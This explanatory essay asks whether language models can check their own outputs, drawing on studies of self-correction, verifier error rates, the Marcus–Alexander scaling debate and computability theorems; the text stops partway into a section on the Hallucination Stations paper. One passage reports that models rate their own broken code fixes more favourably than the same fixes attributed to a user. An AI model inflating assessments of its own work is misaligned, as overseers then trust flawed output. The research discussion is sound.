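# Can AI systems learn to verify their own outputs, and what do the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 show about later systems?

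## What it means for an AI system to check its own work

In artificial intelligence, self-verification means that a system judges whether its own output is correct. It matters most for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they present their mistakes in fluent prose and have often failed to find them when a user asked them to check.

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The surrounding software samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The same loop produces both an essay and the model's verdict on that essay. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text.

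The early record of failure centres on OpenAI's models. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable model before it. They did not train it for particular tasks. A user described the task in text, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model continued the text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then tuned it by reinforcement learning on human feedback, in which the model tries out responses and training shifts it towards the kind that people rate highly. OpenAI kept the model's size and most of its design secret. GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but the report also lists as a limitation that it can be confidently wrong, "not taking care to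 double-check work".

### Four activities under one name

Self-checking can mean judging an answer, revising it, choosing between several answers, or stating confidence in one. Evidence about one of these abilities does not necessarily apply to the others.

Judging is the simplest form of self-checking. The model receives a question and a proposed answer and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, compares each verdict with the truth. This gives four possible outcomes, since the model can pass or reject a right answer and pass or reject a wrong one. Passing a wrong answer, called a false pass, does the most damage because a user who trusts the check will trust the mistake too.

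Revising, or self-correction, means changing the answer after such a judgement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, prompted models for an answer, then for a review of it, then for a new answer in light of the review. One problem concerned a party host who needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will stay away. GPT-3.5, a model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, took off the quarter twice and got $18. On review it found the slip and gave the right figure, $24. Another problem asked what two yogurts a day cost over 30 days, at four for $5. The model gave $75, which is right. Told to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that did not exist and moved to a wrong answer. (GPT-4, too, mostly scored lower after such reviews than before them.)

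Revising an answer requires judging it, even if the judgement isn't recorded, and revisions usually fail because the judgement is wrong. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found wide agreement that models can correct an answer when they get reliable feedback, but models have trouble producing that feedback themselves.

In choosing, the software samples several answers to the same question and keeps one, by majority vote or by a score. Kamoi and colleagues don't call this self-correction because it doesn't improve any of the answers, and they note that it depends on the right answer appearing reasonably often among the samples.

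A model can also give its confidence as a number instead of a verdict. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a common method. The experimenter asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token, ignoring any text it would go on to generate. The confidence is P(True) divided by P(True) + P(False). Someone has to choose a threshold to turn this number into a pass or a fail, and a bad choice can make the results unreliable even when the number is informative.

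These distinctions are less clear in newer models, which check themselves unprompted during their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning they write before answering. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". Such phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrase count does not measure how many of those checks found an error.

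### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A checker then passes 95% of the right answers but also 80% of the wrong ones. That lets through 57 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so 64% of the answers that pass are right, compared with 60% before the check.

If the checker instead passes only 20% of the wrong answers and nothing else changes, it accepts 57 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 88% of the 65 accepted answers are right.

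Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the checker passes right answers, divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The lenient checker multiplies them by 0.95/0.80, about 1.19, and the strict one by 0.95/0.20, which is 4.75. The pass rate for right answers has little room to rise because it is already near its maximum of 1, but the pass rate for wrong answers can keep falling towards zero. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how often it passes wrong answers. A checker that passes right and wrong answers equally often is useless because it leaves the odds unchanged.

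Lu and colleagues call the improvement "verifier gain", which is the share of passed answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 4 points for the lenient checker and 28 for the strict one. If the software keeps sampling answers until the checker passes one, accuracy should approach the share of passed answers that are right. They tested this across 144 pairings of an answering model and a checking model. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement well, and did so better with ten attempts allowed than with three.

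Measured checkers fall all over this range. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable checkers, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised scoring model, which passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but threw out 39.2% of the right ones. Applied to the same hundred answers, those rates would give:

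| Checker | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Number passing, of 100 | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (invented) | 95% | 80% | 89 | 64% |
| Strict (invented) | 95% | 20% | 65 | 88% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 64 | 79% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 37 | 98% |

The result in the last row looks best, but it involves losing about 24 good answers. It also comes from a test in which researchers created the wrong answers artificially, and those may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

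A checker's usefulness also depends on how hard the questions are. If only 10 of the 100 answers are right, the strict checker passes about 28, and only about a third of those are right. Checkers also tend to make more mistakes on wrong answers, the ones they are meant to catch. In tests on questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Such a checker can look accurate on easy questions, where nearly all the answers are right, and still catch very few errors.

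### Who does the checking

The simplest way to have a model check its work is to ask it in the same conversation. Its answer is then part of the text it continues, which makes the check measurably less accurate. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software and then rated each fix from 0 to 10 for correctness, while test programs established which fixes worked. When the model saw its fix in a new conversation, as something a user had supplied, it rated a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and to 89% when the model gave its rating in the same response as the fix. The ratings rose mainly for broken fixes. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the effect.

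A fresh copy, meaning the same model with none of the earlier conversation, avoids that problem, though the benefit may sometimes be small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code and found no significant difference between reviews in the original session and reviews in a new one. Song had to discard one run of doubtful origin, so this is weak evidence against a benefit. A fresh copy also has the same parameters and training as the model that wrote the answer. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker of a different family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more likely one model was to accept the other's mistakes.

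Researchers call checking or correction *intrinsic* when it uses nothing but the model itself, whether in the same conversation or as a fresh copy. A verifier is a model, or a mode of a model, specially trained to judge outputs, often on solutions labeled right or wrong.

An external checker is anything outside the model that tests its output, such as a calculator, a set of software tests, a person, or another model. The best kind is a *sound* checker, which never accepts a wrong output. A checker is sound only relative to what it examines. For example, a program can pass every test in a set and still crash on an input the tests don't include. For many tasks, no sound checker exists. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) observes that people most easily mistake a language model for a competent critic on these same tasks.

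Some experiments that appear to test self-correction also rely on an external checker. The experimenter compares each answer with the known correct answer, called the oracle label, and stops the revision as soon as they match. Huang and colleagues traced several reported successes of self-correction to this practice, and the gains vanished when they removed the labels.

### Three readings of "cannot"

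The claim that a model cannot verify itself may apply only to one model under one prompt, in which case a better prompt is enough to refute it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. Across 14 open models, the rate of recovery from the error was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%, which shows that the models could correct planted errors they had left uncorrected under the original prompt. Planted errors are a special case, though. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

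The sentence may instead be about a way of training. Published text mostly shows finished answers without the corrections that led to them, so a model that learns from it sees few examples of people noticing mistakes. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the data that developers use to tune ordinary chat models, and the typical example contained none. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the gap by 76%. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training small models to answer better did little to improve their judgement of their own answers, while training them to judge did improve it.

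The claim that AI systems cannot reliably check their own work may instead be about every system with a given architecture, the computational design that stays the same when developers change a model's size, training or tools. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both belong to a family of designs called Transformers. No number of failed models can prove a claim this strong, because a model with different training might succeed. Proving it requires an argument from the design itself, and one model of that design that reliably checked its own work would disprove it. "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", by Huang and colleagues, makes a much weaker claim. Its title ends in "Yet", and its conclusions are about current models.

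### The engineering view and the fixed-limit view

On the engineering view, judging an answer is a task like translation or arithmetic, and models get better at it when training rewards them for it. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so its failures as a checker reflect that training and give little evidence of what a Transformer can do. Checks also don't have to be perfect on this view. Cutting false passes from 80% to 20% makes a nearly useless check valuable, and engineers can attach a calculator or a test program where it would do better still.

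Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) state the fixed-limit view most sharply in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that a language model spends a constant amount of time on each token, however hard the question. Asked whether a theorem follows from a set of premises, it answers yes or no as quickly as it would answer anything else, even though a correct procedure for that problem may run forever. So it cannot be working out the answer. They take it to be retrieving something approximate from an enormous memory. In their view, although checking a solution often takes less computation than finding one, a system that retrieves its answers gets no benefit from this, because it retrieves its verdicts from the same memory. Any guarantee has to come from a sound external checker, so they propose that the model suggest plans and outside critics vet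 them.

Even Kambhampati and colleagues allow that a model might produce sensible critiques if its training included corrections as well as correct text, though they see no reason to expect them otherwise. Both camps also recommend external checkers wherever they exist. They disagree about tasks that have no such checker and about how to treat the chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues set it aside in a footnote, arguing that writing out steps changes the prompt or the training. An engineer would reply that those steps are the model's own work. If so, constant time per token does not set a fixed limit on the time per verdict, since a model can write more tokens before giving its verdict on a harder check, though whether it uses them well has to be measured.

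## When does a present failure say something about future systems?

On both the engineering view and the fixed-limit view, we would expect GPT-3 and GPT-4 to often miss their own mistakes. Choosing between the views therefore depends on how much we can infer about future machines from the failures of a present one. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) addressed this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* when he answered a group of objections he called "arguments from various disabilities".

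Turing considered objections that grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do X, where X might be falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience or being the subject of its own thought. People seldom gave reasons, and Turing suspected that most of them were generalising, without noticing it, from the thousands of machines they had seen. Those machines were all ugly and useless for anything but one narrow purpose, so people concluded that machines have to be like that. English children, he added, may decide by the same reasoning that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the machines' shortcomings came from their very small storage, which engineers could enlarge.

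One of those Xs comes close to self-verification. Turing thought a machine could be its own subject matter, much as an equation is the subject matter of a machine solving it. The machine might help write its own programs, or observe the results of its own behaviour and modify those programs to do better. He expected this in the near future.

This removes a bad argument that machines can't succeed, but it doesn't show that any particular machine will. Generalising from past cases is often sensible (Turing's own example is the burnt child who avoids the fire), but it works only if the new case shares whatever produced the old result. Small storage caused many of the failures people had seen by 1950, and later machines had more storage. So we need to know what caused GPT-4's failures at checking its own outputs, and whether its successors share that cause.

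### The Marcus–Alexander exchange

The best-known argument about this for language models took place over about a week in June 2022. It drew on 157 tests of GPT-3 that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had published in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so an acquaintance ran the tests. Most were run at two settings, one at which the model always gives its most probable continuation and one that allows some randomness. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) count 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

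In one failed test, someone has dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's, hasn't collected them, and asks where they are. In another, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained but their bathing suit is clean and stylish, and GPT-3 writes that the lawyer wears the bathing suit to court.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gave a newer version of GPT-3 six prompts that the original had failed. It got four clearly right. It now correctly located clothes left at the dry cleaner's, but still had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Alexander saw this as part of a pattern in which critics list a model's flaws, a bigger model fixes most of them, and the critics draw up a new list.

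In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that some examples no longer made the models fail, but said that every kind of failure remained. He and Davis had sorted the failures into errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, errors in tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. He asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a newer model had solved any of these. In his view, the models had learned more word sequences without forming any model of the world, so the improvement involved "zero qualitative change". He added that the published examples might have been included in the secret training data. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 and more data, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access.

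Davis had a more technical complaint, which Marcus passed on, that Alexander had retested only the questions the old version got wrong, "so he couldn't detect backsliding". If two versions of a model each get a random half of 100 questions right, the second will get right about 25 of the 50 that the first got wrong. Retesting only those 50 would make the second version look much better, but would miss the 25 or so questions that only the first got right. Davis reran the whole set and found fewer wild answers, some old failures corrected, some backsliding, and a much smaller overall improvement than Alexander's six prompts had suggested.

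Six prompts are very few in any case. If a new version were no better than the old and got each question right with probability 0.45, roughly the original success rate, it would still get four or more of six right about a quarter of the time. (That is generous to chance, because questions a model has failed are usually harder than average.)

Researchers can also select examples that show failure. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, calls his own list "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says he left out about ten successes with one story. Such a list shows that a type of mistake occurs, but readers also need the successes to learn how often it occurs.

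Alexander (2022) replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He declined the bet because he also expected GPT-4 to make plenty of mistakes, but he disagreed about what such mistakes prove. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 had about 100 billion and reasoned noticeably better. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, which would make it 100,000 times the size of GPT-2 and 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, though he called this figure the "irresponsible" answer because nobody knows how to make the comparison. He did not see how this sequence showed that no system of the same type would ever reason well. He asked what would stop a later model from solving 100% of all reasoning problems if GPT-2 could solve 20% and GPT-3 40%.

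Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with GPT-3's 63%. Five-year-olds reason worse than adults but aren't missing any part of the brain, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a system is missing a component. The quiz was short and only one child took it, so the result can't support much more than that.

He then gave probabilities for what he did believe:

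- 97% that before 2030 someone will release a language model based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) that Marcus admits is significantly better than the best of 2022
- 66% that before 2030 such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning
- 90% that the first system most people accept as equal to human intelligence will descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3
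- 66% that this will happen without a shift to the hand-built symbolic components that Marcus favours
- 40% that it will happen without any further paradigm shift at all

The last figure shows that the two men agreed on a lot. Alexander thought it more likely than not that some basic idea was still missing, and said he was close to 50–50 on whether world-modelling grows out of simpler pattern recognition as networks get bigger. Marcus limited his claim to large language models "on their own" and exempted systems that combine them with symbolic ones.

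I.e. both predicted that GPT-4 would fail often, so watching it fail could not settle anything between them.

The problem with the bet is that a day's search will find failures in any system that makes mistakes. Marcus conceded that it might take a three-paragraph prompt to break GPT-4, where one paragraph had been enough for GPT-3. That would be a large improvement, but all six of his categories of failure would still count as present, because one example is enough for each. A claim that a kind of failure persists should include a rate, such as the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts.

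Alexander's side of the argument has a weakness too. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* points out that the usual case for further scaling rests entirely on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2. That case also generalises from the systems people have seen, and from only two of them.

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to predict which of its flaws later versions would overcome. He expected them to fix surface problems such as arithmetic errors and weakness in languages other than English. He thought other limits were fundamental, including the lack of a body and the inability to design complex artifacts. He called the tendency to invent facts and state them confidently, the flaw closest to poor self-checking, "more challenging", but he also expected each generation to make fewer errors. Etzioni gave reasons for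 classifying the flaws this way but no test that would show whether he had misclassified one.

### Old results, reported as current limits

Even a well-measured failure can mislead if readers lose track of which model failed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected cases of this from research on language processing. His main example is an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang from 2017. They took a reading test called SQuAD, in which a system answers questions about a passage, and added distracting text that fooled the best systems of the day but not people. Researchers went on citing the result for years as a fact about "current" systems. The systems that Jia and Liang studied had learned the task from scratch, however, while later ones first trained on large amounts of general text. Bowman gives these scores, out of 100:

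| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First distracting set | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second distracting set | 50 | 72 | 77 |

Within two years the error rate on the distracting sets had halved, so the 2017 figures were badly out of date by 2020. But the table also gives some support to Marcus's view. The drop in score caused by distraction shrank by more than half but did not disappear. It was 42 points on the first set and 31 on the second for ReasoNet, and still 20 and 12 for XLNet.

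Such delays were normal. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models, and none of them studied a model released after summer 2019. Five looked only at BERT, which was nearly three years old. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance. DeBERTa, a newer model with a nearly identical architecture, scored 96%, so BERT's architecture was not the reason for its low score.

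Bowman also warns about tests made up of questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero on such a test by construction, however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. He doesn't ask the same of reported successes, because developers try to carry successes over into the next model and to get rid of failures, so a success is the better guide to later systems.

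Bowman mainly blames an overreaction to hype, but one can accept his examples and still doubt that explanation. Researchers have more ordinary reasons to rely on old results. A new method looks better beside a weak predecessor, and once a paper becomes the standard citation for a problem, few people check which models it tested. Bowman's warning about old results holds under either explanation.

A stronger reply is that some failures outlast serious attempts to remove them, and those deserve more weight than failures nobody has worked on. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes a possible example. Systematicity is the ability to apply known rules to new combinations of known parts, and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted in the 1980s that neural networks could explain it. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network to have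 this ability, and reported that one version was "perfectly systematic". The 2026 study found that this version failed when tested with slightly different rules. It sometimes interpreted a string correctly but failed after a minor change to the string. This is good evidence against the claim of perfection, but weaker evidence about large language models, because Lake and Baroni had trained their network for one very particular task, which is the sort of detail Bowman wants people to state.

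### Performance and competence

A failure may also be a poor guide to what the model that failed can do. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system is capable of, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at a supported one. They expect the unsupported object to fall, and their poor hand control hides this when they handle toys.

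The distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, his failure was stronger evidence that he lacked the ability to learn a language.

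Firestone thought he had found a similar case in machines. Researchers had trained nine convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, which people learn from about six examples, the best network stayed near chance after a million. Firestone considered and ruled out other explanations, such as blurred vision, unequal answer choices and a task designed around humans. He concluded that the difference was deep, but allowed that another test might prove him wrong.

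Three years later, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. A standard convolutional network trained from scratch on line-drawn squiggles again did no better than chance. They then gave the same squiggle training to a network with the same architecture that had already learned to match millions of pictures with their captions, a method called CLIP. It scored 97.7% on shapes it had never seen. A Transformer trained the same way scored 99.6%, and averaged 97.8% on three other kinds of object, including photographs.

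The success had limits. Transformers trained on photographs instead of squiggles scored 50% on squiggles, which is no better than guessing, and one training run in five of the best combination generalised much worse than the others. The networks had also seen many pictures beforehand, so they may not have learned this relation efficiently. Still, the result showed that the architecture had not been the obstacle. Firestone had considered nearly everything about the test but had not varied what the networks learned before it. It is easy to make the same mistake about GPT-3 and GPT-4, because their early critics could change the prompt but not the training.

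A language model can fail a test of an ability it has, just as an infant can fail one because its hands are clumsy. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the causes of such failures auxiliary factors and describe three types. First, a test may demand something besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is better English may pick "Every child have studied", even though it assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied" when it reads the two without being asked to compare them. Second, the model may have too little computation available, as when it must answer without a chain of thought. Third, one process inside the model may interfere with another. Researchers have found networks that had learned a general method for a type of addition but still gave wrong answers because they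 had also memorised answers, which interfered with the method.

All three could affect self-checking. Tsui found that the single word "Wait" led models to correct errors they had otherwise let stand, which looks like a case of the first or second. In a more recent example, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models made logical errors while writing proofs. When asked about those steps afterwards, every model recognised all of its errors and rated most of them as trivial. The models evidently had the knowledge but did not apply it while writing. They were asked only about steps already known to be wrong, so the result doesn't show how many correct steps they would reject.

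In July 2020 the writer and researcher Gwern (2020) wrote of GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In his experience, when GPT-3 failed at something, he could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked. He argued that the important question is whether *any* prompt works. For instance, GPT-3 had scored below chance on a test of word meanings, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. Its arithmetic also improved greatly when people put commas in the numbers. Gwern wanted critics to report which prompts and settings they had tried before claiming that a model could not do something, let alone that no future model could.

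This is persuasive for a poem or a translation, since nobody writes a good one by luck, but random guessing gets about half of right-or-wrong verdicts correct. If someone tries 1,000 prompts on ten answers and every prompt produces pure guesses, there is still a 62% chance that at least one prompt gets all ten verdicts right. To show that a model can check answers, an experimenter has to choose the prompt first and then test it on new problems. Users also have to choose a prompt before they know the right answers.

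If the distinction is taken too far, no claim of ability can be refuted, because some untried prompt might always reveal the ability. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this by treating both successes and failures as evidence that further findings can overturn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning about both. Nim's case suggests identifying the factor blamed for a failure, removing it, and checking whether the failure persists.

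### How much one failure weighs

Probability theory makes this more exact. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the method.

Take two hypotheses. On the first, a fixed limit prevents any model with GPT-4's architecture from checking its own answers reliably. On the second, reliable checking is an engineering problem that nobody has solved yet. Suppose that GPT-4 would fail a given test of self-checking with probability 0.99 under the fixed limit and 0.9 under the engineering problem. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

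odds after = odds before × (0.99 / 0.9) = odds before × 1.1

Someone who began with even odds should now favour the fixed limit by 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52%. GPT-4's failure barely changes their view because they expected it either way. A success would have had a probability of 0.01 under the fixed limit and 0.1 under the engineering problem, so it would have moved the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the engineering problem.

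Ten failures on rewordings of one request to one model are weaker evidence than ten independent failures. Ten independent failures with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would multiply the odds by 2.6. With rewordings, once the first has failed, both hypotheses make it very likely that the second will too, so the ratio for each further failure falls close to 1. If the probabilities are then 0.999 and 0.98, ten more failures multiply the odds by only 1.2.

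Repeated failures provide evidence about future systems faster when each new test rules out a different explanation for the failures. Each probability in the next table assumes that the failures in the rows above it have already happened.

| What fails | Probability under a fixed limit | Probability under an engineering problem | Odds for a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked to check its answers | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 to 1 |
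| GPT-4, after a wide search for better prompts | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.4 to 1 |
| A much larger model of the same design | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.9 to 1 |
| That model, after direct training to judge answers | 0.99 | 0.30 | 6.4 to 1 |
| That model, after a second and unrelated training method | 0.99 | 0.50 | 12.6 to 1 |

The fourth row changes the odds most because it tests the engineering view's strongest prediction, that such training should usually work. If the training had succeeded, the odds would have gone from 1.9:1 in favour of a fixed limit to about 36:1 against it.

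People who disagree about self-verification will disagree about these numbers too. Someone who expects the first few training attempts to fail for mundane reasons might put 0.6 in the fourth row instead of 0.3, so the failure would multiply the odds by 1.65 rather than 3.3. But choosing numbers at least makes both sides commit before the result comes in and agree on what counts as failure. They could bet on whether a system "passes more than 20% of wrong answers on new problems, after training." "Makes mistakes when checking" would be a poor test because its probability is near 1 on either hypothesis, as it was for Marcus's bet.

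### What would count as evidence

A proof could establish a limit on future systems without this slow accumulation of evidence, but only for systems that meet its assumptions and only for the exact claim it proves. Bowman gives the example of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bowman considers the argument sound if meaning is a relation between words and the world outside language. But it doesn't show how well such a system will translate or do any other task that takes place entirely in text, although many papers cite it as if it did. A theorem about self-checking needs the same scrutiny of what it assumes and what it proves, including whether it allows the model a chain of thought.

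A flat trend shows that more of one thing, such as training data, doesn't help, but a different change may still improve the system. The networks in Firestone's example stayed near chance even after a million training examples, but a different kind of training raised the same design to 97.7%.

| Observation | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that covers successors | A fixed limit, for every system that meets the assumptions | Systems with tools, more computation or another design; useful checking that falls short of the proof's standard |
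| False passes stay equally common as models grow | Size alone is not the remedy | Whether different training would help |
| A model still passes many wrong answers after direct training to judge | A fixed limit, more strongly with each unrelated method that fails | Whether the training data or the reward was at fault |
| A trained model catches its own errors on new problems, with no outside help | The engineering view; it refutes a claim that no model of that design can do this | Whether the skill carries over to other subjects and harder problems |
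| A system succeeds only with an external checker | Engineers can build a reliable system around the model; mild support for a limit in the model itself | Tasks for which no such checker exists |

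## Theorems said to rule out reliable self-checking

In 1936, Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. People have since used this result, along with several newer theorems, to argue that language models can never reliably check their own work.

### Undecidability and Gödel

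Suppose a program H could always solve the halting problem. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H returns about it, so H is wrong about at least one program. In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. For example, no program can decide for every other program whether it sorts lists correctly.

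*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies the halting problem to language models and concludes that a model must "guess or refuse", and so will be wrong about infinitely many programs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) counts refusal as a failure because it "reveals incompleteness". But a checker that refuses to pass a program hasn't passed anything wrong. If it passes a program only after finding a proof that the program stops, and otherwise returns "don't know", it is sound. Turing's theorem implies only that such a checker, if it always returns something, will return "don't know" for some programs that do stop.

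The theorem also concerns a checker that must handle any program, including one like D. A model checking its own work has an advantage because it wrote the program, so it can stick to loops that count down from 100 and supply a proof with the code. Software tests and proof checkers are also programs, so undecidability is no reason to trust them more than a model.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, sounds closer to self-verification. It applies to formal theories whose axioms a program can list and that contain enough arithmetic to express statements about their own proofs. If such a theory is consistent, meaning that its axioms lead to no contradiction, it cannot prove its own consistency.

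Checking a particular proof is a much smaller task. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a short program can check the lines one by one. The unprovable statement is that, among all possible proofs, none ends in a contradiction. Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof wouldn't be very reassuring, since everything follows from inconsistent axioms, including the claim that they are consistent. A language model is not a consistent theory to begin with, and how often it passes wrong answers has to be measured. Turing discussed the objection from Gödel in his 1950 paper and replied that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits.

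### What one pass can compute

Other theorems apply specifically to Transformers. A Transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare this process to a circuit of logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a Transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits of reasonable size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates.

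Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that many ordinary problems lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from A to B. If they are right, a Transformer that must give its verdict in the next token cannot be trained to judge the claim "there is no route" correctly for networks of every size.

A chain of thought changes this because the text the model has already written can serve as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems that some Transformer can solve if it may write t(n) tokens before answering a question of length n. They prove that

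TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where TIME(x) stands for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about x steps. (The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors.) The left-hand side means that a Transformer can carry out t steps of any such machine by writing t tokens.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. A Transformer has no tape, so in the proof each token records one step of the machine: its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current square of the tape, the Transformer adds up all past moves to get the machine's position, then uses attention to find the symbol last written there.

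The number of tokens makes a large difference:

| Tokens before the answer | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, but still not the route problem, if the usual conjectures hold |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |
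| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

So the limited time per token that Kambhampati and colleagues pointed to restricts only the verdicts a model gives immediately.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. The proof also assumes an idealised form of attention, although Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention is enough when the chain of thought has no limit. The construction needs about n² tokens to solve the route problem on a map of n tokens. A street map of 1,000 tokens would therefore need about a million, several times the 256,000-token limit that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example for real models. Shorter methods may exist, but a model can run out of tokens for a check that it could perform in principle.

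### *Hallucination Stations*

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that models can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor verify the results, because both require too much computation. Press coverage made the paper widely known, with headlines such as Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

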